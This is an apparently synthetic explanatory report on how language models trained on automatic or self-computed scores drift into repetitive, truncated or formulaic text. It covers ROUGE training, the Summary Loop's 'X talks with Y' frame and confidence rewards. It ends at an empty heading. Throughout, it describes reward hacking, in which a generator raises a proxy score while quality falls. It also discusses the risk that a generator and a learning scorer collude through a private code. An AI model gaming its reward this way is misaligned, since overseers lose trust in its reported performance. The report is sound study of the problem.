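# Repetitive and formulaic text from language models trained on automatic scores, and the training guard rails against it

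## What is a self-scored objective, and what goes wrong with it?

A language model can learn to write summaries without human-written examples. During training it drafts a summary, a program scores the draft, and an update makes high-scoring drafts more likely. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for news articles. In one case, the model came to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z". Part of the score measured how many blanked-out keywords of the article a second model could restore after reading the summary, and a sentence with three slots for the article's names and topics was enough to restore a few. The score did not depend on whether X had talked with Y, and the statement was often false.

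A *self-scored objective* is a training goal that a program computes from the generator's own output, using rules, frozen models or the generator itself, with no human-written target. Developers don't have to collect examples, but the generator tends to drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. To counter this, developers have added *guard rails*, rules that cut the score during training when they detect a known kind of bad output.

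### One step of training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given an input and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy* and each token is an action.

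The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise. It usually arrives once, when the output is complete. A training step then samples an output, computes its reward, compares that with a reference value called the *baseline*, and adjusts the model so that the output becomes more likely if it beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short. The general formula, known as the policy gradient, is

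$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input (an article, say), $y$ is the output, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The policy produces $y$ when given $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase it fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over inputs and over outputs sampled from the policy, which in practice is estimated from a few samples. Inside the brackets, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes this particular output more probable. The reward $r(x,y)$ minus the baseline $b(x)$ determines how far to move the parameters in that direction, or in the opposite direction if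 the difference is negative.

The formula doesn't include the derivative of the reward, so the scorer can be any program that returns a number, even one that counts words. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used this property to train a captioning model directly on evaluation metrics that have no usable derivative.

The baseline is there to reduce noise. Suppose a model can write only two summaries, one worth 10 points and one worth 11. Without a baseline, sampling the worse one still pushes its probability up, with a force of 10, and only over many samples does the better one win. With a baseline of 10.5 the worse summary gets a push of −0.5 and the better one +0.5, so every sample points the right way. Averaged over many samples, the two procedures move the model identically. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible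 outputs always sum to 1, so a constant push on all of them changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Rennie and colleagues used the reward of the model's *greedy* output, produced by always picking the most likely next word, as the baseline. Another common choice is the average reward of several outputs for the same input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a variant in which the baseline for each output is the average reward of the others.

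Two features of this step matter for the later problems. In the simpler algorithms, one number covers the whole output, so every token in a winning summary gets the same weight, including tokens that contributed nothing. The comparison is also relative, so a poor output gains probability whenever it beats the baseline, which early in training may be the score of an even worse output.

### Proxy scores and over-optimisation

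Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so training uses a *proxy score*, a computable number that stands in for the quality people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^\star(x,y)$ for the true objective and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy, and call the difference between them the proxy gap. The gap does harm when the proxy ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective, because some updates then make the worse output more likely. A proxy that scored every output ten points too high would still train the same model.

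*Over-optimisation*, also called reward hacking, is training that keeps raising the proxy score while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in an artificial setting. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large "gold" model play the part of the human judge. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, then trained text generators against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later declined. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

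$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from where they started (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training past that point makes the text worse by the gold model's standard.

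More human data raises the limit slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of human-style comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed in training. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 40 percent. The exact formula applies to proxies fitted to comparisons, so it does not carry over to a keyword-restoring score, which uses none.

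Accuracy can rise and then fall when a model is trained on a self-scored objective. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for agreement among its own sampled answers. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with training on the true answers. Then it fell while the reward kept rising. Careful tuning only delayed the fall, to around 1,000 steps in the most stable configuration. The problem is easy to measure in mathematics because each answer can be checked, but it could go unnoticed for longer in summaries, which have no answer key.

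Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. According to Lambert, an over-optimised model really has become better at the proxy, and the fault lies in the metric. The usual check for overfitting, scoring the model on documents held back from training, will therefore not reveal the problem if the score is the same proxy, because the model's summaries of unseen articles will score well too.

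### Where automatic scores come from

Some automatic scores measure *overlap with a human reference*. Rennie and colleagues trained a captioning system on images that each came with five human captions, and its reward, CIDEr, compared the generated caption with those. Summarization has long used ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. These scores don't count as self-scored because a person has to supply the reference first. Over-optimisation can still happen with a human reference, and Laban and colleagues recall that early reinforcement learning on ROUGE led to unreadable summaries.

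Other scores come from *frozen scoring models*, which stay fixed while the generator trains. The Summary Loop used one model to fill in the blanks of the masked article, which gave the *coverage score*, and a language model whose rescaled probability for the summary was the *fluency score*. Laban and colleagues froze both because scorers trained alongside the summarizer might have adapted to it in ways that raised the scores without improving the summaries. Objectives built this way are self-scored. The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied are a borderline case. They are also frozen and need no reference text, but they were built using human preferences or a stand-in for them.

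The remaining source is the *generator's own confidence or agreement*, which is self-scored in the most literal sense. A confidence reward can be as simple as the average log-probability that the model gives to its own tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the output, and the numerator is the log-probability of the whole output, which equals the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. An agreement reward, or *self-consistency reward*, goes to answers that match the majority of the model's own samples. Both kinds, according to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), reinforce outputs the model is already confident about.

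When a frozen model does the scoring, the generator can raise its score only by writing different text. A confidence reward depends on the generator's own parameters $\theta$, so the score of an unchanged sentence rises as training makes the model more confident in it.

### What the bad text looks like

The failures take a few recognisable forms. Suppose the input is an article about a town council that closed a bridge because engineers found cracks in it.

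- Repetition, the same words or phrases recurring within one output: "The council closed the bridge, the council closed the bridge, the council closed the bridge."
- Fragments: "The council closed the bridge on Monday after engineers found that the". Laban and colleagues often saw partial sentences when the summarizer ran into the length limit without producing its end marker.
- Overlong text: "The council, which is the body that governs the town, has taken the decision to close, that is to say to shut, the bridge, which crosses the river."
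- Very short text: "Bridge closed." He and colleagues got overly brief answers from a reward that multiplied token probabilities together. Each extra token multiplies in another number below 1, so stopping early raises the score.
- Frame-filling, one sentence pattern for many inputs with only the names and key terms changed: "The mayor talks with engineers about the bridge", and for the next article, "The minister talks with farmers about the drought."

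A reader can spot most of these in a single output. Frame-filling is harder to spot because each sentence may look acceptable alone, and the pattern shows only across many outputs. In an extreme case of frame-filling, a model trained for too long on self-consistency gave the same final answer to nearly any prompt (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*).

### Loops that need no reward

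Repetition also has an older cause, unrelated to training on a score. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an ordinary language model of the time, continue web documents, and compared ways of picking the next token. When the program always picked the most likely token, about 74 percent of the passages ended in a repeating phrase, compared with 0.28 percent of human text. Drawing tokens at random according to the model's own probabilities lowered the figure to 0.22 percent, but the text was often incoherent. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from how the tokens were picked. They also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next repetition more probable.

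Such *decoding loops* still occur in models newer than GPT-2. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open models that reason at length before answering. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely token, a small model trained to imitate a larger one looped in 30 percent of its responses, and the larger one in 4 percent. Their explanation is that a useful next step is harder to learn than restating a known fact. If the right step should have a probability of 0.7 but the model cannot tell it from four others, each of the five gets 0.14, and the restatement, at 0.3, becomes the most likely choice. More random sampling breaks most of these loops but does not fix the model's failure to learn the right step. Loops also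 make models more expensive to run. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied small models that transcribe scanned pages and report that one looping request, which runs until it reaches the length limit, can nearly double the computing time for a set of requests.

Sampling from the model at ordinary randomness is a rough way to tell the two causes apart. A decoding loop should mostly disappear, because the model gives plenty of probability to better continuations that the picking rule was passing over. Drift from training on a score should persist, because training has moved probability onto the bad text. The test becomes less reliable as training goes on, because the model's choices become less random. When nearly all the probability is on one token, random sampling and picking the likeliest token produce almost the same text. He et al. found that their agreement reward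 reduced the randomness of the model's choices faster than training on true answers did.

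## How can a program score a summary without a human example?

Researchers began looking for such a score after training on ROUGE, the measure of overlap with a human-written summary, had produced unreadable text.

### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a generated summary has in common with a human-written *reference* summary, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which balances how much of the reference the summary contains against how much of the summary comes from the reference:

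$$F = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Here $m$ is the number of matches, $c$ is the length of the generated summary and $r$ is the length of the reference, all counted in words (or in word pairs for ROUGE-2).

Suppose the reference is "The council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks", and the model writes "The council found cracks after engineers closed the bridge". The model's sentence gets the facts wrong, but it uses the same nine words, so its ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.0. Its ROUGE-2 is 0.63 and its ROUGE-L is 0.56. A correct paraphrase, "Officials shut the crossing because of structural damage", shares only the word "the" with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.12.

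### Training on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summarizer on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each paired with a reference summary. They compared three kinds of training. The supervised model learned to predict each next word of the reference. A second model started from the supervised one and went through reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward and the score of its own greedy summary as the baseline. The third model minimised a mixture of the two losses,

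$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{supervised}}$$

with $\gamma = 0.9984$. The extreme value is there because the two losses differ greatly in size.

For 100 test articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance. The table gives ROUGE multiplied by 100, as is customary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
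|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only with reinforcement learning had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but wrote the least readable summaries. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a motor-racing article began sensibly and then continued "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with about 42 for the supervised model's summary of the same article and 44 for the summary by the model trained with both methods.

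The F1 formula suggests why such debris pays. Adding one word to a summary raises $c$ by 1, and raises $m$ by 1 if the word matches. If the word has a probability $p$ of matching, the expected score goes up whenever

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{c+r+1} > \frac{2m}{c+r}, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad p > \frac{F}{2}$$

At a ROUGE-L of about 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has a better than one-in-five chance of extending the match. Common words such as "in" and "the" may well have that chance, whether or not they complete a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

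Their ratings say little about repetition, because at test time they barred all the models from writing the same three-word sequence twice.

Mixing in supervised training restored readability in this experiment, but it did not always work elsewhere. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) also used a mixed loss, with a different summarizer. Adding ROUGE-L as a reward raised the ROUGE-L score from 37.4 to 41.6. But when three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles, average readability was 7.07 without the reward and 2.14 with it. The summaries often started reasonably and became meaningless as they went on.

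### How well ROUGE tracks human judgement

ROUGE had become the standard score because, averaged over many articles, it ranks better summarizers above worse ones fairly reliably. Reinforcement learning instead uses it to decide which of two summaries of the same article should become more likely, and ROUGE is much less reliable for that.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) found that ROUGE scores agree only weakly with human ratings. The ratings covered 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with one human-written and four machine-written summaries for each article. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the ROUGE variant (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The paper counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the best two for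 its article. Only about 40 percent of the summaries that ROUGE picked out as good met this standard.

A model trained on human ratings of 2,500 summaries learned to predict a rating from the article and the summary alone. Its correlation with human judgement was about 0.5, and about 56 percent of the summaries it picked were good. When it replaced ROUGE-L as the reward for training one summarizer, the summarizer's ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but raters preferred its summaries for 75 percent of the 20 articles tested and the ROUGE-trained ones for 15 percent. This reward needs no reference summaries once training starts, but it isn't self-scored in this report's sense because it depends on the human ratings.

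### Questions the summary should answer

A program can also test whether a summary contains the information in an article. Scialom and colleagues turned sentences from each article into fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding names of people, places and organisations. A question-answering model then tried to fill in the blanks using only the summary. One score measured how much its answers overlapped with the hidden names. Another, the confidence score, was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

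They compared these scores with the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The confidence score had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. These correlations are all weak, but the confidence score did better than ROUGE-L and doesn't need a reference summary. They also tested the probability that a language model assigned to each summary. This probability had a correlation of 0.21 with readability but only 0.08 with relevance, so it was somewhat related to how well a summary was written but barely related to its content.

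Their training still relied on people. The reward combined the two question-answering scores with ROUGE-L, and they chose the weights to fit human ratings. For articles without a reference, they dropped ROUGE-L. In the best configuration, half the training data came from the test articles without their references, and average relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.80 while readability stayed about the same. So a score computed from the article alone could improve a summarizer that had already learned from human examples, but it was still unknown whether such scores could train one from scratch.

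### The Summary Loop

In July 2020, Laban, Canny and colleagues presented *The Summary Loop*, a method that uses neither reference summaries nor ratings. In their conference slides, they showed the broken motor-racing summary and proposed starting instead from a definition of a summary as a brief, fluent text that covers the main points of a document. They set a word limit for brevity and wrote one score for coverage and another for fluency. According to the slides, a developer who wants to repeat the method in another language or field needs at least 100,000 documents, a target length, and two kinds of pretrained language model.

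One round of training goes as follows.

1. The summarizer, which starts out as a copy of GPT-2, receives an article and writes a summary within the word limit.
2. A program blanks out the article's keywords.
3. A second model fills in the blanks with the help of the summary, and the program counts how many it gets right. This gives the coverage score.
4. A third model scores how fluent the summary is.
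5. The program adds the two scores, giving coverage five times the weight of fluency.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the summarizer, with the total of its greedy summary for the same article as the baseline.

### Choosing the blanks

The program picks keywords by *tf-idf*, a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of a document. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w, D) = \text{tf}(w, D) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

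where $\text{tf}(w,D)$ is how often the word $w$ occurs in the document $D$, $N$ is the number of documents in a collection, and $\text{df}(w)$ is how many of them contain $w$. Laban and colleagues used a collection of 5,000 news articles. The word "the" occurs in practically all of them, so the logarithm is close to zero and the word scores almost nothing however often it appears. If "cracks" occurs in 50 of the 5,000, its logarithm is about 4.6, and three uses in the bridge article give it a score of nearly 14.

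The program takes the 15 words with the highest scores and blanks out every occurrence of each. There can therefore be many more than 15 blanks, and a word that the article uses often accounts for more of them. Blanking too many words would make the task impossible, and with too few, the summarizer would improve its score little by including more. However, summarizers trained with 10, 12, 15 and 20 blanked words differed only slightly.

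### The coverage score

The model that fills in the blanks is BERT, a language model whose original training consisted largely of guessing hidden words. It receives the summary, a separator, and the masked article, and it predicts a word for each blank. *Raw coverage* is the fraction it gets right:

$$\text{RawCov}(D,S) = \frac{\big|\{\, i \in I_M : F_i = D_i \,\}\big|}{|I_M|}$$

Here $I_M$ is the set of blanked positions, $D_i$ is the article's original word at position $i$, and $F_i$ is the word BERT filled in there when given the summary $S$.

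BERT can guess some blanks from the rest of the article. If "Chile" is visible near the word "capital", for example, then "Santiago" is a good guess without any summary. The program therefore runs BERT a second time with an empty summary and subtracts the result:

$$\text{Coverage}(D,S) = \text{RawCov}(D,S) - \text{RawCov}(D, \text{“ ”})$$

Laban and colleagues first had to train BERT for this task. The method was meant to avoid using pairs of articles and summaries, so they used the first 50 words of each article in place of its summary. The training took about five hours on one graphics card.

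They checked the score on human-written headlines and on human-written summaries from two datasets, Newsroom and CNN/Daily Mail. For comparison, they scored the opening words of articles, cut to the same average lengths.

| Text in place of the summary | Average words | Raw coverage | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.334 | 0 |
| Human headlines | 9.6 | 0.478 | 0.144 |
| First 10 words | 10 | 0.428 | 0.094 |
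| Newsroom summaries | 23.4 | 0.525 | 0.191 |
| First 24 words | 24 | 0.537 | 0.203 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 45.8 | 0.726 | 0.392 |
| First 46 words | 46 | 0.649 | 0.315 |

BERT filled a third of the blanks correctly without a summary, and just under half when given a human-written headline. Human-written text scored higher than the article's opening at two of the three lengths, even though BERT had been trained on openings. This suggests that BERT can use reworded information, and that the score measures more than whether the summary repeats the keywords. Longer texts generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.56 between length and raw coverage, which is why the method needs a word limit.

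Subtracting the empty-summary term makes the numbers easier to interpret but doesn't affect the training updates. Training compares two summaries of the same article, and the term is the same for both, so it cancels. The coverage part of the update depends only on the blanks where the two summaries lead to different results.

### The fluency score

Training a summarizer on coverage alone would not reward it for writing sentences, because the blanked-out words are keywords, and articles, pronouns and punctuation rarely help to restore them. *Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a related system for simplifying text. Trained without its fluency score, that system produced strings such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone".

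The Summary Loop's fluency score comes from a separate GPT-2 model that Laban and colleagues trained further on news, so that it would favour text that reads like news. They print the formula as

$$\text{Fluency}(S) = 1 - \frac{LM(S) - LP_{\text{low}}}{LP_{\text{high}} - LP_{\text{low}}}$$

and describe $LM(S)$ as the log-probability of the summary. Taken literally, that would reward the wrong texts. A more probable summary has a higher log-probability, which makes the fraction larger and the fluency score lower. The formula works if $LM(S)$ is a loss, a number that is low for probable text. This is also how their appendix describes it, as a normalised "log-perplexity", which is

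$$LM(S) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t=1}^{|S|} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

with $|S|$ the number of tokens in the summary and $s_t$ the token at position $t$. $LP_{\text{low}}$ is then the loss of ideal text and earns a fluency of 1, while $LP_{\text{high}}$ earns 0. If the two were set at 2 and 6, say, a summary with an average loss of 4 would score 0.5.

Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so a summary doesn't lose points just for being longer. *Keep it Simple* supports this reading, since its fluency score is modelled on the Summary Loop's and uses the average log-likelihood. A sum would favour very short summaries, for the same reason that He and colleagues got overly brief answers when they multiplied token probabilities.

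Human headlines average 0.479 on this score, with a wide spread. "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" gets 0.75. "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" gets 0.16, although a football fan would easily understand it. Standard constructions score higher than the compressed style of headlines.

### Adding the two scores

Before any guard-rail penalty, the total is

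$$R(D,S) = 5 \times \text{Coverage}(D,S) + 1 \times \text{Fluency}(S)$$

An average human headline would score

$$5 \times 0.144 + 0.479 = 1.199$$

or about 1.2, of which coverage supplies 0.72.

The weights determine how much fluency the summarizer can give up for coverage and still raise its total score. If each of the 15 keywords occurs once in an article, restoring one more blank adds 1/15 to the coverage and 0.33 to the total. The two headlines above differ in fluency by 0.59, so a summarizer that switched from the smoother style to the rougher one would raise its total if the switch restored two more blanks. A keyword that fills a fifth of the blanks adds a whole point if BERT could not have guessed it, as much as the entire usual range of the fluency score, from 0 to 1.

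An example about protests in Chile shows that coverage can rise with length even when the writing gets worse. The version of the summarizer with a 10-word limit wrote "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago", which had a coverage of 0.22. Another version, with a 24-word limit, wrote that "Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit", and added that the summit was due in November. The second summary is garbled, but its coverage was 0.33. The extra 0.11 adds 0.55 to the total, so the first summary would get a higher total only if the second lost more than 0.55 for fluency.

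Copying also earns a high total. On the CNN and Daily Mail test articles, human summaries averaged 0.392 for coverage and 0.612 for fluency, for a total of about 2.57. The first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged, averaged 0.421 and 0.656, for a total of about 2.76. Part of that lead comes from length, since the copied sentences averaged 84 words and the human summaries about 59. Still, a summarizer can score well on both measures by copying, and the 10-word version learned to copy first, during the first two days of a ten-day training run.

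### Why the scorers stay frozen

Laban and colleagues froze the two scoring models for fear that models trained together might "coordinate and cheat".

The summarizer earns a coverage reward when BERT fills in the blanks correctly. If BERT were still learning, its own training would push towards the same result, and the two could settle on a private code. An opening "However", for instance, might come to mean that the article is about an election, and BERT would respond by filling in "vote", "party" and "candidate". The coverage score would rise even though the summary told a human reader nothing. A fluency model that kept learning from the summarizer's output would have a similar weakness, because it would come to assign that output a high probability whatever it looked like. A frozen BERT was trained only on ordinary news text, so a summary has to contain information in a form that such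 a model can already use.

The disadvantage of a frozen scorer is that it keeps its flaws, and the summarizer can find them during training. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban and colleagues note that a generator can learn to exploit a fixed language model, for example by altering capitalisation. They again used a fixed fluency model, but added a second model that they trained alongside the generator to distinguish generated text from human text. A coverage model trained this way would improve by helping the summarizer, and the two could develop a private code. That is much less likely with the second fluency model, because it improves by detecting the generator's text.

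### What the two scores leave out

Neither score measures whether a summary is true. Coverage depends on whether BERT can restore the keywords, and fluency on whether the words form a probable sequence. One test article reported that religious wedding services had fallen out of favour in Britain, but the Summary Loop wrote that "British couples are opting for religious ceremonies". This is false but fluent, and the word "religious" can help BERT fill a blank just as well when the statement is false. Laban (2021), in *Unsupervised Text Generation and its Application to News Interfaces*, calls the lack of factual consistency a major limitation of this and similar systems. The paper on the Summary Loop suggests adding a fact-checking model as a further score.

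A language model's score measures grammar only indirectly. Laban and colleagues point out that the model gives higher scores to likely sequences of words, which are often but not necessarily grammatical. One summary of an article about a singer's daughter in hospital ended with "She is the same condition." A single missing word may lower the score only slightly when the score is averaged over all the tokens of a summary. To address this, Laban and colleagues propose using a parser or a model trained on human judgements of grammaticality.

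Both scores also cover one summary at a time, so the total $R(D,S)$ depends only on one article and its summary, regardless of what the model wrote for other articles. A summarizer can therefore use the same sentence pattern for every article without losing points for repetition.

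## Why does repetition score well?

Repeating a phrase within one summary can raise the summary's score, mainly because language models assign high probability to repeated text. Any score based on probability therefore tends to go up. Scores that count matches, or that come from a judge model, can also reward repetition if they don't penalize redundant words.

### Repeated text is probable text

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a language model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then fed it the same sentence 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it gave to each token in every copy. With the sentence "The council closed the bridge", for example, they would compare the probability of "bridge" in the second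 copy with its probability in the first.

Xu and colleagues measured how repetition affects the probability of text under a language model, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens, and further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. Even the random strings became more probable with repetition, but the real sentences started out more probable, rose faster, and reached a high level after only a few copies. This is a problem for training on a probability score, because such training pushes a generator towards probable sentences, which gain most from repetition.

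People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row (0.02 percent of the time in the Wikipedia text), so the model can't have learned to do this by imitating them. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned to copy because names and set phrases recur in ordinary documents. When a few words match an earlier passage, the word that came next there is usually a good guess. The model then copies whole sentences in the same way. Cardoso and colleagues describe the same feedback in the small models of 2026 and doubt that it has a single cause. They point to repetitive training text, the goal of maximising probability, the way networks represent patterns internally, and the rule for picking tokens.

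A frozen scoring model has the same weakness as a generator. It processes a summary from left to right and gives the second copy of a phrase a much higher probability than the first.

Training may remove the weakness. Xu and colleagues made artificial documents by repeating one sentence until it filled the model's input, then trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. They mixed in ordinary text so that the model would still copy names where it should. Its output became less repetitive, and its predictions of normal text got no worse. They did this to improve text generators, but a fluency scorer trained the same way should also reward repetition less.

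### Averages reward padding and products reward brevity

How much repetition raises a score depends on how the score combines the tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a text has ten tokens, each with a log-probability of −2 (a probability of about 0.14), and the generator then adds ten repeated tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.2 (a probability of about 0.82).

| Text | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean log-probability |
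|---|---|---|
| Ten original tokens | −20 | −2.0 |
| The same, plus ten repeated tokens | −22 | −1.1 |

The mean has improved and the sum has got worse. More generally, let the original text have $n$ tokens with a mean log-probability of $\bar\ell$, and let the generator add $k$ tokens with a mean of $\ell'$. Then

$$\frac{n\bar\ell + k\ell'}{n+k} > \bar\ell \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \ell' > \bar\ell$$

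So padding raises the mean whenever the added tokens are more probable than the text's average, and repeated tokens usually are. In the example, 90 repeated tokens bring the mean to −0.38, and adding more keeps raising it towards −0.2.

Adding $k$ tokens with average log-probability $\ell'$ changes the sum of log-probabilities by $k\ell'$. A log-probability is never above zero, so adding text can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. The logarithm of a product of probabilities equals the sum of their logarithms, so a reward based on the product also favours stopping early. In the example, the ten repeated tokens cut the product to about 14 percent of its previous value.

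The mean can also rise when the generator leaves out less probable tokens. An answer with ten tokens at a log-probability of −0.2 and ten at −2 has a mean of −1.1. If the generator drops the ten less probable tokens and the rest keep their probabilities, the mean rises to −0.2. An averaged score therefore favours text with a higher proportion of predictable tokens, which is not always the longer text. A generator can raise that proportion by adding predictable tokens or by cutting less predictable ones.

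### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same mathematics problems with each reward, and tuned the settings separately for each one. Two of the rewards use *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token.

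| Reward | What it measures | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Whether the final answer matches the most common one among the model's samples | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | How far the next-token probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over the output | Gradual decline |
| Probability | The product of the probabilities of all the tokens | Answers became too short |
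| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log-probability of the tokens in the output | Answers filled with repetition |
| Token-level entropy | How low the entropy is at each position, on average | Answers filled with repetition |

In the last three rows, the product led to short text and two of the averages led to padding, as the arithmetic would suggest. According to He and colleagues' analysis, all five rewards work by sharpening preferences the model already had, but the formula greatly affected what the bad text looked like.

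The two gentler rewards, majority voting and self-certainty, lasted at least one full pass through the training problems without collapsing. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so repeating a line of the working doesn't raise the reward. Self-certainty's stability is harder to explain because it is also an average over tokens. Averaging alone therefore doesn't guarantee a collapse into repetition. He et al. think self-certainty is less aggressive because it compares the model's probabilities with an even spread and doesn't push directly for probable tokens.

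The product reward favours short answers, and He and colleagues suggest correcting this by using the average log-probability. But that average is the trajectory-level reward in the table, and training on it ended in repetition. The correction would probably replace the bias towards short answers with repetition.

Because the confidence rewards depend on the model itself, an update that makes a repeated phrase more probable also raises the reward for writing it again.

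### Outputs that shrink and still repeat

Averaged rewards don't always make outputs longer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems. Four runs each used a different confidence reward, averaged over tokens, and a fifth rewarded the model for programs that passed tests. The table compares the outputs after 100 steps with those near the start of training.

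| Training | Length in tokens | Repetition ratio | Density of reasoning words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | about 7,300 | 0.001 | 12.5 |
| Four confidence rewards, step 100 | 731 to 1,049 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| Passing tests, step 100 | about 5,300 | 0.002 | 11.4 |

With the confidence rewards, the outputs became more than 85 percent shorter, but their repetition ratio rose to at least 17 times its earlier level. A penalty on long outputs would not have caught this repetition.

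The deletion example above suggests why the outputs shrank. A model's next token is probably hardest to predict in passages where it weighs alternatives, so leaving them out raises the average. The fall in reasoning words fits this explanation. The length limit may also have contributed. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens during training, and its outputs started at about 7,300, so it had little room for padding.

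Accuracy didn't fall at first. The model trained on token-level entropy solved 16.6 percent of the test problems at step 30, slightly more than the 15.4 percent that the model trained on the test-based reward solved at step 100. Later, the confidence rewards stopped improving accuracy or lowered it, and the model trained on self-certainty solved 9.3 percent at step 200. Its confidence had risen for wrong programs as well as right ones, which made confidence less useful for telling them apart.

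How much the outputs shrank and how much they repeated varied with the training data. In another experiment, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* trained the models on 279 problems from the test benchmark, and the outputs took longer to shrink. One reward, based on the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, led to a repetition ratio of 0.18, while the ratio for the other three stayed below 0.05.

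### Scores that charge nothing for extra words

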